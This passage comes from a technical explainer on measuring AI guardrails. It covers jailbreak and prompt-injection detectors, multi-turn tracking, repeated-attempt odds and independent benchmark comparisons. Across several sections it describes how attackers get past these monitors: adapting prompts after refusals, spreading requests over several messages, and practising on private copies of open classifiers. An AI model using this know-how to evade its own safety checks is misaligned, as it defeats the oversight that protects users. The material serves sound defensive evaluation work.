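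The public version aims to mark only the names of private people, which makes some of its test results hard to interpret. Uppala measured a recall of 28% for people's names on English sentences from MultiCoNER, a dataset of general text, but many of those names probably belong to public figures, which the filter is supposed to leave unmarked. The same problem affects the tests in other scripts. Uppala measured an F1 of about 3% for Ukrainian and 4% for Persian on MultiCoNER, whereas OpenAI's own test on synthetic personal data found about 90% for Russian and 88% for Arabic. The two tests differ in both language and task, so a team with users in any of these languages would need its own test.

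Presidio offers a simpler solution, an allow list of terms that it should never flag. A news company could add the names of current ministers. But this would also expose any private customer who shares a minister's name.

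## How are jailbreak attempts detected, and why do products favour recall?

Products tend to favour recall for jailbreak attempts because the people who write them want to get past the rules, and can change the prompt and try again after each refusal. Most people who write an insult or type out a phone number aren't thinking about the guardrail. But recall is harder to interpret for jailbreak attempts, because researchers disagree about which prompts to count and because attackers adapt.

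### Form and intent

If someone uses a well-known jailbreak template to ask for a pancake recipe, a detector of form should flag the prompt because the template is designed to override the model's instructions, but a detector of harmful intent should pass it because the recipe is harmless. If someone bluntly asks for something dangerous, only the detector of harmful intent should flag the request.

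| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | Neither flags it | Only the intent detector flags it |
| Jailbreak template | Only the form detector flags it | Both flag it |

Only the harmful request in a template clearly fits the earlier definition of a jailbreak attempt, so neither detector matches that definition exactly.

The choice of labels can make a perfect detector look poor. For example, a test might contain 700 plain harmless prompts, 100 blunt harmful requests, 100 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and 100 harmless prompts written as jailbreaks. A detector that judges only form, and makes no mistakes by that definition, flags the 200 prompts written as jailbreaks. If the test's labels are based on intent, 100 of those flags are wrong and the detector misses the 100 blunt requests, so its precision and recall are both 50%.

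Meta designed Prompt Guard 2, its small open classifier, to judge prompts by their form. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work.

Detector rankings can reverse for the same reason. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on JailbreakBench, a public test whose harmless prompts cover the same subjects as its harmful ones. Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, caught 95% of the harmful prompts, Prompt Guard 2 caught 50%, and Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught none. On attacks spread over several messages, Prompt Guard 2 caught 60% and Qwen3Guard caught 36%. A detector that looks for the form of an attack has little to find in a plainly worded request, so the JailbreakBench result probably reflects how the prompts are labelled more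 than how good the detectors are.

If a team's main model reliably refuses blunt requests, a form detector catches much of what remains. Otherwise, the team also needs an intent detector.

### Small classifiers trained on known attacks

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. In Albrethsen and colleagues' test, the larger one took 4 milliseconds per message, compared with 64 for Qwen3Guard. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the product has to split longer inputs and check the pieces in parallel.

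Meta's Prompt Guard documentation counts both jailbreaks and prompt injections as prompt attacks. The first version of the classifier had a separate label for injections, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. A team can still tell the two apart by recording whether the flagged text came from the user or from a document.

The classifier's results vary widely between test sets. Mozilla.ai's page on the same model, *Prompt Guard*, lists a recall of 97% on one set of attacks but an F1 of 24% on another, so at least one of precision and recall was 24% or lower on the second set. Mozilla.ai also measured a false-positive rate of 3.2% on harmless prompts chosen to resemble injections.

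Recall also varies between kinds of attack. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2024 version of Prompt Guard on six families of jailbreak. Prompt Guard caught every hand-written prompt, but missed 94% of the prompts in one family and all of those in another. Its average miss rate was 41%, but this would have been different with a different mix of attacks.

### Language models as judges

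A team can also ask a general language model whether the user in a conversation is attempting a jailbreak, as OpenAI's guardrails library does. OpenAI tested this check with four of its older models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks.

| Model | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 3.0 s |
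| gpt-5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 7.4 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 96.8% | 50.0% | 0% | 1.5 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 83.2% | 83.2% | 0% | 7.1 s |

At 90% recall, the precision of the library's default model implies that it flags about 3% of harmless conversations. But at 95% recall, its precision falls to 50%, the same as flagging every conversation in this balanced set. If the false-positive rate can be no higher than 1%, its recall is zero. The model probably gives many conversations the same score, as with the stated confidence described earlier.

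The two larger models performed almost perfectly, but the test used a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI chose. Both models also take three to seven seconds, a long wait before the main model starts.

The library also has a prompt-injection check, described in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, in which a language model compares each of the agent's actions with the user's request. If the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting and it also tries to read her bank accounts, the check should flag the second action. On this check, the default model had a recall of 98.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. The two checks used different test sets, but this task is probably easier because the model can compare each action with the request.

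### Reading the token probabilities

SelfGrader also uses a language model to grade the prompt, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (malicious). It reads the probability that the model assigns to every possible grade, rather than relying on the grade the model writes. The score is the average of the grades, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns 60% to a grade of 80, 30% to 90 and 10% to 20, the score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 77. The written grade would usually have been 80, and many other prompts would have received the same grade.

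SelfGrader then asks the opposite question, how harmless the prompt is, and calculates a second score in the same way. If that score is 15, it subtracts it from 100 to get 85 and averages the two results:

(77 + 85) / 2 = 81

The default threshold is 50, so the guardrail blocks this prompt. Before averaging, SelfGrader keeps only the 20 or so most likely grades, because very unlikely ones can distort the score.

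Both questions are necessary. When Zhang and colleagues removed the question about harmlessness, the false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 29.3%. When they removed the question about malice, the share of attacks that got past the guardrail rose from 2.5% to 48.5%. The instructions also contain graded example prompts, and without these examples 70.3% of attacks got through. A team with a different policy would therefore have to write new examples and test them.

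SelfGrader usually uses the main model for grading, which saves memory and adds about 0.8 seconds of delay. It needs token probabilities, so if the main model's provider doesn't reveal them, a team could use a second model for the grading. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method and report no results from outside groups.

### Tracking a whole conversation

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless, so a guardrail that reads one message at a time has nothing to flag. Giving it the whole conversation may not help. In Albrethsen and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 42% when it read the whole conversation and 51% when it read only the last five messages, perhaps because the harmless parts made the signs of an attack harder to detect.

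DeepContext instead keeps a running summary. A small language model turns each new message into a list of numbers, and a second network uses them to update a memory of 2,048 numbers. For each number in the memory, the update is

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × proposed value

The network calculates the proposed value from the message and the existing memory. It also calculates z, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the message changes the memory. If the old value is 0.2, the proposed value is 0.8 and z is 0.5, the new value is 0.5. A greeting might produce a z near 0 and leave the memory almost unchanged. The final classifier uses both the memory and the latest message, so it can still catch a single-prompt attack. Each check takes 19 milliseconds.

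Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext, developed by their employer Highflame, on 1,010 conversations. Of these, 210 were jailbreak attempts over several messages and 800 were harmless. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Detector | Recall | Precision in the test | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% of conversations were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
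| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 3.5% | 19% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 5.0% | 11% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 3.1% | 16% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 5.9% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 84% | 1.8% | 17% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shield | 11% | 62% | 1.8% | 6% |

DeepContext caught many more attacks than the other detectors in a test where 21% of the conversations were attacks. If only 1% were, four out of five of its flags would be wrong, so most products couldn't block every conversation it flagged.

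The comparison also favours DeepContext in some ways. Three of the test's data sources also supplied training examples, although no conversation appears in both sets. The attacks have a median of seven messages and the harmless conversations have four, so a detector that tracks the conversation may gain a little from length alone. With only 210 attacks, the recall is uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction.

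The timing of the flag also matters. DeepContext needed an average of 4.2 messages to detect an attack, and Prompt Guard 2 needed 5.8. A correct flag counts towards recall even if the main model has already given the harmful answer.

### The case for recall

A classifier's mistakes on toxic comments are mostly accidents, but jailbreak attackers look for mistakes. Once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse it, and it may also work on other systems. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, warns that when hackers find an unknown weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it.

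A miss does much more harm when people share the prompt that got through. Suppose a harmful answer is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 500 people use the prompt before the company notices. The miss is then 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the rule described earlier gives a threshold of 1 / 1,001, or about 0.001.

Help with a weapon or a cyberattack can cause severe harm even if the user shares nothing. To catch such requests, a product can reasonably accept many false alarms, especially if it reroutes flagged prompts to a more limited model instead of blocking them.

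The argument for favouring recall is weaker for a shop's support assistant. If the worst result of a jailbreak is a rude poem about the courier, missing one does little more harm than missing a toxic message. A shop that checks every refund against the price of the order doesn't need a jailbreak detector to prevent excessive refunds.

A detector can also easily achieve high recall by flagging too many harmless prompts. QGuard caught every attack in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless prompts. The false alarm rate also depends on the product. DeepContext made some of its mistakes on complex conversations about function calls, apparently because it misclassified technical instructions as malicious code, so a coding assistant would probably see more false alarms than a recipe app.

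### Repeated attempts

If a guardrail has 95% recall and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Recall per attempt | At least one of 20 passes | At least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

A jailbreak attempt that passes the check doesn't always get a harmful answer, because the main model may still refuse. Zhang and colleagues measured both steps with Llama-3-8B as the main model, averaging over the six families of attack.

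| Guardrail on the prompt | Attacks that passed the check | Attacks that led to a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard | 70.1% | 9.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.7% | 2.7% |
| WildGuard | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 0.1% |

About 13% of the attacks that got past Llama Guard led to a harmful answer. If the same share applied to a guardrail with 95% recall, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts would be about 12%, compared with 64% if every attack that got through led to one.

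The table also shows why recall on attempts is a poor guide to protection. Llama Guard stopped 30% of the attacks but reduced harmful answers only from 10.0% to 9.2%, so the main model would probably have refused most of those attacks anyway. Prompt Guard and WildGuard let through similar shares of attacks, but those that passed WildGuard led to more than twice as many harmful answers. This is mainly because Prompt Guard stopped every attack in the most successful family, while WildGuard stopped almost none of them.

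Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who sends the same prompt 20 times to a guardrail that always gives the same verdict learns nothing after the first attempt. A skilled attacker does better than the calculation suggests, because each refusal helps them improve the next prompt. In one test where the attack adapted like this, 93% of the prompts got past Prompt Guard, compared with the 41% average for the six families above. Recall on a fixed test set therefore overstates how well a guardrail protects against an attacker who adapts.

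Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect. Suppose the product suspends an account after three flags. At 95% recall, the chance that the attacker gets a prompt past the guardrail before the third flag is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

The rule has to count flags over a limited period. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, an honest user has about a 32% chance of collecting at least three false flags in 200 messages, but only about a 0.1% chance in 20. Suspension also doesn't stop an attacker who opens new accounts or practises on a private copy of a publicly downloadable classifier.

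### Is 95% a failing grade?

Simon Willison is deeply suspicious of vendors who claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web application security. Three months later, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* (2025), he called 99% a failing grade too, because an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that work.

Willison was responding to an article in *The Economist* that compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. The article recommends that AI developers also rely on tolerances and redundancy instead of searching for a perfect fix. Willison mostly agrees about software built on language models, but not about its security. An attacker deliberately looks for the weak point, whereas flaws in iron occur by chance.

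A detector is only one layer of defence, and the other layers add less protection when they fail on the same prompts. If the detector misses an attack, the main model can still refuse, an output guardrail can catch the answer, and limits on tools can prevent the damage. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through only 0.1% if they fail independently, but 10% if the same prompts defeat all three. The evidence described earlier is closer to the second case, since GuardrailAgent's output check caught only about 16% of the successful jailbreaks that its input check had missed.

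Willison's own remedy doesn't depend on detection. An agent can leak data if it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, so he recommends removing one of the three, usually the last. He also discusses a design that sets the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to her boss, an instruction hidden in the calendar might change the email's text but not its recipient.

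These remedies work against prompt injection, which is what Willison was writing about. In many jailbreaks, the harm is the answer the attacker receives, and removing the model's tools doesn't stop it from giving that answer. A company offering a general chatbot therefore has to rely on refusals and detectors. Whether 95% is enough depends on how much damage a single success can do. One successful injection could expose a whole customer database, while one rude answer embarrasses the company briefly.

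### What Vassilev proved

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to guardrails. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST summarised it as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

The proof uses a hypothetical checker that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. The statement is "every program that prints prompt x is more than n bits long", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text, so the statement must be true for some of them.

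If the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts, a simple program could try every forbidden prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepted one, then print that prompt. The program has to contain the number n, but writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million. For a large enough n, the whole program would be shorter than n bits and would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true.

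The checker can't verify a particular fact about the length of programs, but a guardrail doesn't need that fact to block a prompt. A guardrail that blocks everything lets no attack through, so the proof can't show that some attack passes every possible guardrail. Vassilev's broader conclusion, that some prompt will always get through, rests more on his practical arguments that language offers countless ways to hide an intention and that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern model's context window.

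In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce any text, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one exists only if an algorithm can decide which answers are forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy against all programs that would take a harmful action when run. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails that check programs before they run.

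Real models produce answers of limited length, so the list of forbidden answers is finite. A perfect guardrail therefore exists in principle, though it may not be possible to build one.

None of these proofs sets a limit on precision or recall, so they don't rule out a recall of 99.9% with few false alarms. Amer and colleagues explain why their proof sets no limit. For any pattern of ordinary use, some finite collection of texts covers almost everything the model will produce. A guardrail could pass the permitted texts in that collection and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden answer through, and the team could make false alarms as rare as it liked by using a larger collection.

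A low average error rate doesn't protect against an attacker. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, and each such answer is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. In a million uses, attackers get five harmful answers, which barely change the average error rate but are as bad as 5,000 false alarms. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend writing a policy as a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and against a specified attacker.

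They also point out that rules about actions can be exact, unlike rules about text. If the policy names the forbidden actions and the monitor detects every action in time to stop it, the monitor can block every forbidden action and nothing else. The shop's limit on refunds is one such rule.

Vassilev recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks themselves, update their guardrails when they find one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have. On that view, small gains in recall matter even when recall is already high, because they greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 20 on average to get one past a guardrail with 95% recall, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%.

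## How well do current guardrails do in independent tests?

Many of the results so far come from developers who tested their own guardrail on data they chose. Three comparisons from 2026 tested many companies' systems on the same text. None was written by anyone who sells guardrails, although one was a partnership with NVIDIA.

### How BELLS-O works

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are purpose-built guardrail models or detectors. The others are general language models, such as GPT-5.2, which received a one-line instruction to classify each text as harmful or not.

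The moderation test has 1,400 prompts, with 100 in each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. The categories include hate speech, self-harm, hacking and privacy. The privacy prompts are requests for help with things like stalking someone, so they don't measure how well a system finds personal data in a text, and none of the three comparisons measures that.

A second set contains 1,300 prompts with answers, 1,000 of them harmful. It leaves out hate speech because most hate speech prompts are statements, and an answer that agrees with one adds little new harm.

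Waibl and colleagues wrote some of the harmful prompts, took others from public datasets, and generated the rest with an uncensored version of a Mistral model. In the first run, a small Mistral model acting as a guardrail caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any other system. The researchers suspected that it was recognizing the writing style of a related model, so they had an unrelated model reword the 380 generated prompts. The small model's recall fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. A team that generates test data with a model related to its own guardrail could get a similarly inflated recall score.

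### Harmful prompts and answers

The table shows a selection of the systems. Time and cost are for checking prompts one at a time.

| System | Recall, prompts | False-positive rate, prompts | Recall, answers | False-positive rate, answers | Time | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
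| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 s | $0.03 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 0.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.17 s | $0.11 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
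| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

Qwen3Guard ranks first on prompts only in strict mode, which counts its "Controversial" label as harmful. If that label counted as harmless, recall would drop to 82.3% on prompts and 88.8% on answers, and the model would rank 17th of 24 on prompts.

The best general models do about as well as Qwen3Guard. On prompts, the differences between Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) and Ministral 3B (a small model from Mistral) could be due to chance, but the two general models took two to four times as long as Qwen3Guard. The median speed of the dedicated systems was about five times that of the general models.

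Cost depends largely on how the team runs the model. Checking a million prompts one at a time costs about $129 with Qwen3Guard on a rented processor and $64 with gpt-oss-120b through a provider. When Waibl and colleagues sent Qwen3Guard 512 prompts together on a cheaper processor, the cost fell to about $4 per million. A product needs heavy traffic to fill such batches, and each prompt has to wait for its whole batch.

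The overall ranking can also be wrong for a particular product. Microsoft's text filter caught 53% of all harmful prompts in a single run, including 90% of the hate speech but only 7% of the prompts about hacking. On hate speech, gpt-oss-120b caught 75%, GPT-5.2 64% and Llama Guard 4 42%. A forum that mainly wants to stop abuse would probably do better with Microsoft's filter than with gpt-oss-120b, which ranks second overall. Each of these figures is based on 100 prompts, so it could be off by up to about ten percentage points.

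### What zero false alarms can mean

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but its true false positive rate could still be about 1%. A classifier with that rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As calculated earlier, most flags would be wrong at that rate when harm is rare.

Waibl and colleagues ran the moderation test five times on the same 300 harmless prompts. The repeats show whether a system gives the same verdict each time, but not how it would handle other prompts.

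The harmless prompts are also easy, because they are everyday requests and the test leaves out borderline cases. WildGuard wrongly flagged one of them (0.3%), but it flagged 23% of the dangerous-looking prompts in the test by Lek and colleagues described earlier. Qwen3Guard's strict mode had no false alarms here but wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless prompts from Taiwan.

The harmful text may also be easier to detect than harmful text in real traffic. A model told to be very harmful wrote the answers, and the rewording removed some of the remaining caveats. A jailbroken chatbot may give more hedged answers, which a guardrail could more easily miss.

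### Jailbreak attempts and prompt injections

Waibl and colleagues tested how well five dedicated detectors and 14 general models detect jailbreak attempts, using four datasets. They built two of the datasets, with about 15,500 prompts between them, by rewriting simple requests in many ways, and took the other two from public sources. They counted a harmless request in a jailbreak template as harmless, which disadvantages detectors that look for the form of an attack.

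In the next table, the first false-positive rate is for these harmless requests in templates. The second is for the harmless prompts in two separate prompt-injection datasets. Figures of 1% or more are rounded to whole numbers.

| System | Recall, jailbreaks | False-positive rate, templates | Recall, injections | False-positive rate, injection sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
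| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | 0.3% |
| LLM Guard | 63% | 50% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 52% | 31% | 58% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82% | 8% | 46% | 2% |

Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had the highest recall on jailbreaks (95.3%), but it flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests placed in templates. The median false-positive rate on these requests was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Because there were only five dedicated detectors, their median is LLM Guard's result.

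These rates don't describe ordinary traffic. PIGuard flagged 58.5% of the harmless requests in templates but only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in the injection sets. If one in 100 harmless messages came in a template and the rest resembled the injection sets, PIGuard's overall false-positive rate would be about 0.9%. Lakera Guard, in its default configuration, also flagged 20.3% of the everyday prompts in the moderation test, so its false positives are more widespread.

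The average false-positive rates also depend heavily on a single request. All 836 harmless prompts in the largest dataset are versions of it, and that dataset gets a third of the weight in the average. Prompt Guard 2 flagged about 52% of these prompts, compared with 13% and 29% of the harmless prompts in the two other datasets that have any.

Recall varies just as widely. Prompt Guard 2 caught 93% of the prompts in a public collection of real jailbreaks, but its average recall over the four datasets is 52%. That collection has no harmless prompts in this test, so a team that used it alone could not measure false alarms. For one type of disguise, 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the attempts. The two that caught more also flagged most of the harmless prompts disguised in the same way.

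Newer general models usually raise fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of the harmless requests in templates, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but recall also fell, from 90.5% to 86.4%. A team could have made a similar trade-off by raising a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clearer improvement over Sonnet 4.5, because its false-positive rate fell from 25.6% to 14.4% while recall stayed about the same.

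The best dedicated detectors are much better than general models at catching prompt injections. PIGuard caught 92.1% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. At PIGuard's rates, precision would be about 76% if 1% of messages were injections and 24% if 0.1% were.

The general models might do better with a different instruction, since this one had them judge whether a prompt was harmful, and an injected request can sound innocent. The results also rest on only 462 injections from two datasets, and they differed widely between the two. gpt-oss-120b caught 94% in one and 45% in the other. Both datasets have been public since 2024 or earlier, so developers could have trained their detectors on them.

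### Errors in prompts, reasoning and answers

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be harmful even when the model refuses the request. A guardrail that checks only the answer would miss this, which matters if the product shows or stores the reasoning.

*TRACE*, published in August 2026, compares 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning and final answers. Four models, two of them altered so that they rarely refuse, answered 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Three other language models then voted on whether each text was safe. People labelled a text only when no model in the majority could quote evidence from it to support the vote, so most of the labels come from language models.

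The table gives F1 for some of the guardrail models. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe text at each stage.

| Guardrail model | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
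| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Flagging everything | About 70% | About 63% | About 62% |

About half the text is unsafe, so even a guardrail that flags everything gets a respectable F1. Llama Guard 4 scores lower than that on prompts and reasoning, and ShieldGemma-9B scores lower at all three stages.

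Reasoning is the hardest stage for most of the models. The reasoning set contains a smaller share of unsafe text than the prompt set, but this explains little of the drop in F1. With the error rates it had on prompts, PolyGuard-8B would have had an F1 of about 90% on reasoning instead of 82.6%. Developers train most guardrail models on prompts and answers, so reasoning differs from the text the models were trained on.

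The false-positive rates are much higher than in the moderation test. On prompts, PolyGuard-8B had a precision of 91.9% and a recall of 90.4%, but it flagged 9.1% of the safe prompts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, from Alibaba, flagged 15.8% of the safe reasoning and 14.8% of the safe answers. Waibl and colleagues measured almost the same recall for PolyGuard-Qwen, which appears to be the same model as PolyGuard-8B, but a false-positive rate of only 0.3%.

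The choice of harmless prompts probably explains most of this gap. *TRACE* takes its harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations, which are less tidy than requests picked for being clearly harmless. Some of its "safe" prompts may also be attacks that the voting models mistakenly labeled harmless. The gap greatly affects precision. If 1% of a product's prompts were harmful, PolyGuard's precision would be about 76% at the lower false-positive rate and 9% at the higher one.

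The two tests also gave different results for answers. In *TRACE*, 14 of the 18 models did best on prompts, followed by answers and then reasoning. In the moderation test, 18 of 23 systems caught a larger share of the harmful answers than of the harmful prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, caught 92% of the answers but only 65% of the prompts. The answer set was somewhat easier because it left out hate speech. Its harmful answers were also blatant, which probably helped, whereas the answers in *TRACE* range from refusals to full compliance.

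A guardrail can reach the correct verdict without being able to find the offending passage. *TRACE* compared explanations from three families of guardrail models with the evidence marked in the text, and the best score for overlapping words was about 15%. The score is low partly because a model may explain its verdict in its own words, but a product that redacts harmful sentences and keeps the rest can't rely on these explanations to locate them.

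Naming the type of harm is difficult too. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 for separating safe prompts from unsafe ones, but its F1 for naming the right category was 17%. The best model at naming categories, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, reached 62%. A product that used these labels to choose its response to each type of harm would often choose the wrong one.

### Three public datasets

Artificial Analysis published its comparison in June 2026. It includes several of NVIDIA's own models, though Artificial Analysis states that it carried out the analysis independently. It ran each model on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets:

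- **WildGuardTest** (1,699 prompts) mixes human-written and synthetic prompts. It comes from Ai2, a research institute that also developed WildGuard and trained it on a companion dataset, so WildGuard may have an advantage here.
- **ToxicChat** (5,083 prompts) contains real prompts from a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. About 7% of them are toxic.
- **XSTest** (450 prompts) has 250 harmless prompts with words that often appear in harmful requests, and 200 harmful prompts.

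ToxicChat and XSTest test for false positives in ways that the moderation test's 300 harmless prompts can't. ToxicChat has roughly 4,700 harmless prompts from real users, so a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 47 false alarms. XSTest checks whether a classifier flags prompts because of alarming words instead of what the user is asking for.

The comparison's headline figure averages F1 over the three datasets with equal weight, so a prompt in XSTest counts about 11 times as much as one in ToxicChat. F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both datasets would have an F1 of about 92% on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are harmful, but only 70% on ToxicChat. The gap between the 69% that Lek and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat and the 88% for its prompts in *TRACE* is therefore smaller than it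 looks.

Artificial Analysis also plots recall against specificity for each model, which avoids that problem with F1. However, it tested the models only on prompts without answers, so its ranking doesn't apply to output guardrails.

### Why the rankings differ

ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail model, appeared to flag far too little in one test and far too much in another. In the moderation test, the 2-billion-parameter version caught only 18% of harmful prompts and had no false positives. In *TRACE*, the same version and a larger one both had a much higher false-positive rate than miss rate.

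The policy and settings probably account for some of this difference. Google built ShieldGemma to detect four kinds of harm, while the moderation test covers 11 categories. Artificial Analysis gave ShieldGemma a single broad guideline that goes beyond those four, so that result may differ too.

The accuracy of general models also depends on their instructions. Waibl and colleagues tried three instructions on four models and then used the shortest for every general model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% of the prompts correctly with the short instruction and 84.5% with a longer one, while GPT-5.2 fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. In a ranking based on the longer instruction, the gap between these two models would be 1.6 percentage points instead of 19.4.

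Tests also differ in how they treat missing verdicts. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the moderation prompts, and Waibl and colleagues excluded those prompts from its scores. A live product has to either let such prompts through (fail open) or block them (fail closed).

Published delays are also hard to compare. Artificial Analysis timed most models on newer processors than the moderation test used. Both tests timed OpenAI's moderation service over a network, which added delay, but timed models on local machines.

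Some results are consistent across the tests, however. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are near the top for prompts in both the moderation test and *TRACE*, and Llama Guard 4 is near the bottom in both. A team could use these results to draw up a shortlist, then test those models on its own traffic.

A shortlist also needs regular updating. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists five new "decision models", products that promise fast, cheap classification, including Jev from TypeSafe and a service from OpenAI. None of them appears in the three comparisons. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev with guardrails from Red Hat, but it comes from Red Hat itself.

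## Can several classifiers together catch more and flag less?

Adding a classifier can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the product combines the verdicts. It can reduce both only if the classifiers make different mistakes.

### Letting any check block

The simplest way to combine several checks is to run them side by side and block a message if any of them flags it. Suppose five independent checks each flag 1% of harmless messages. A harmless message has a 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, chance of passing all five, so the product blocks 4.9% of harmless messages. If the checks were not independent, the total could range from 1%, if they all flagged the same messages, to 5%, if no message set off more than one.

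Recall rises too, but usually by less than it would if the checks' misses were independent. With independent misses, two checks that each catch 80% of jailbreak attempts would together catch 96%. But if the second check caught only about 16% of the first one's misses, as GuardrailAgent's output check did, recall would rise from 80% to about 83%.

Checks for different kinds of violation don't raise each other's recall. A product with one check each for toxicity, personal data and jailbreak attempts gets the false alarms of all three, but each kind of violation still has only one check.

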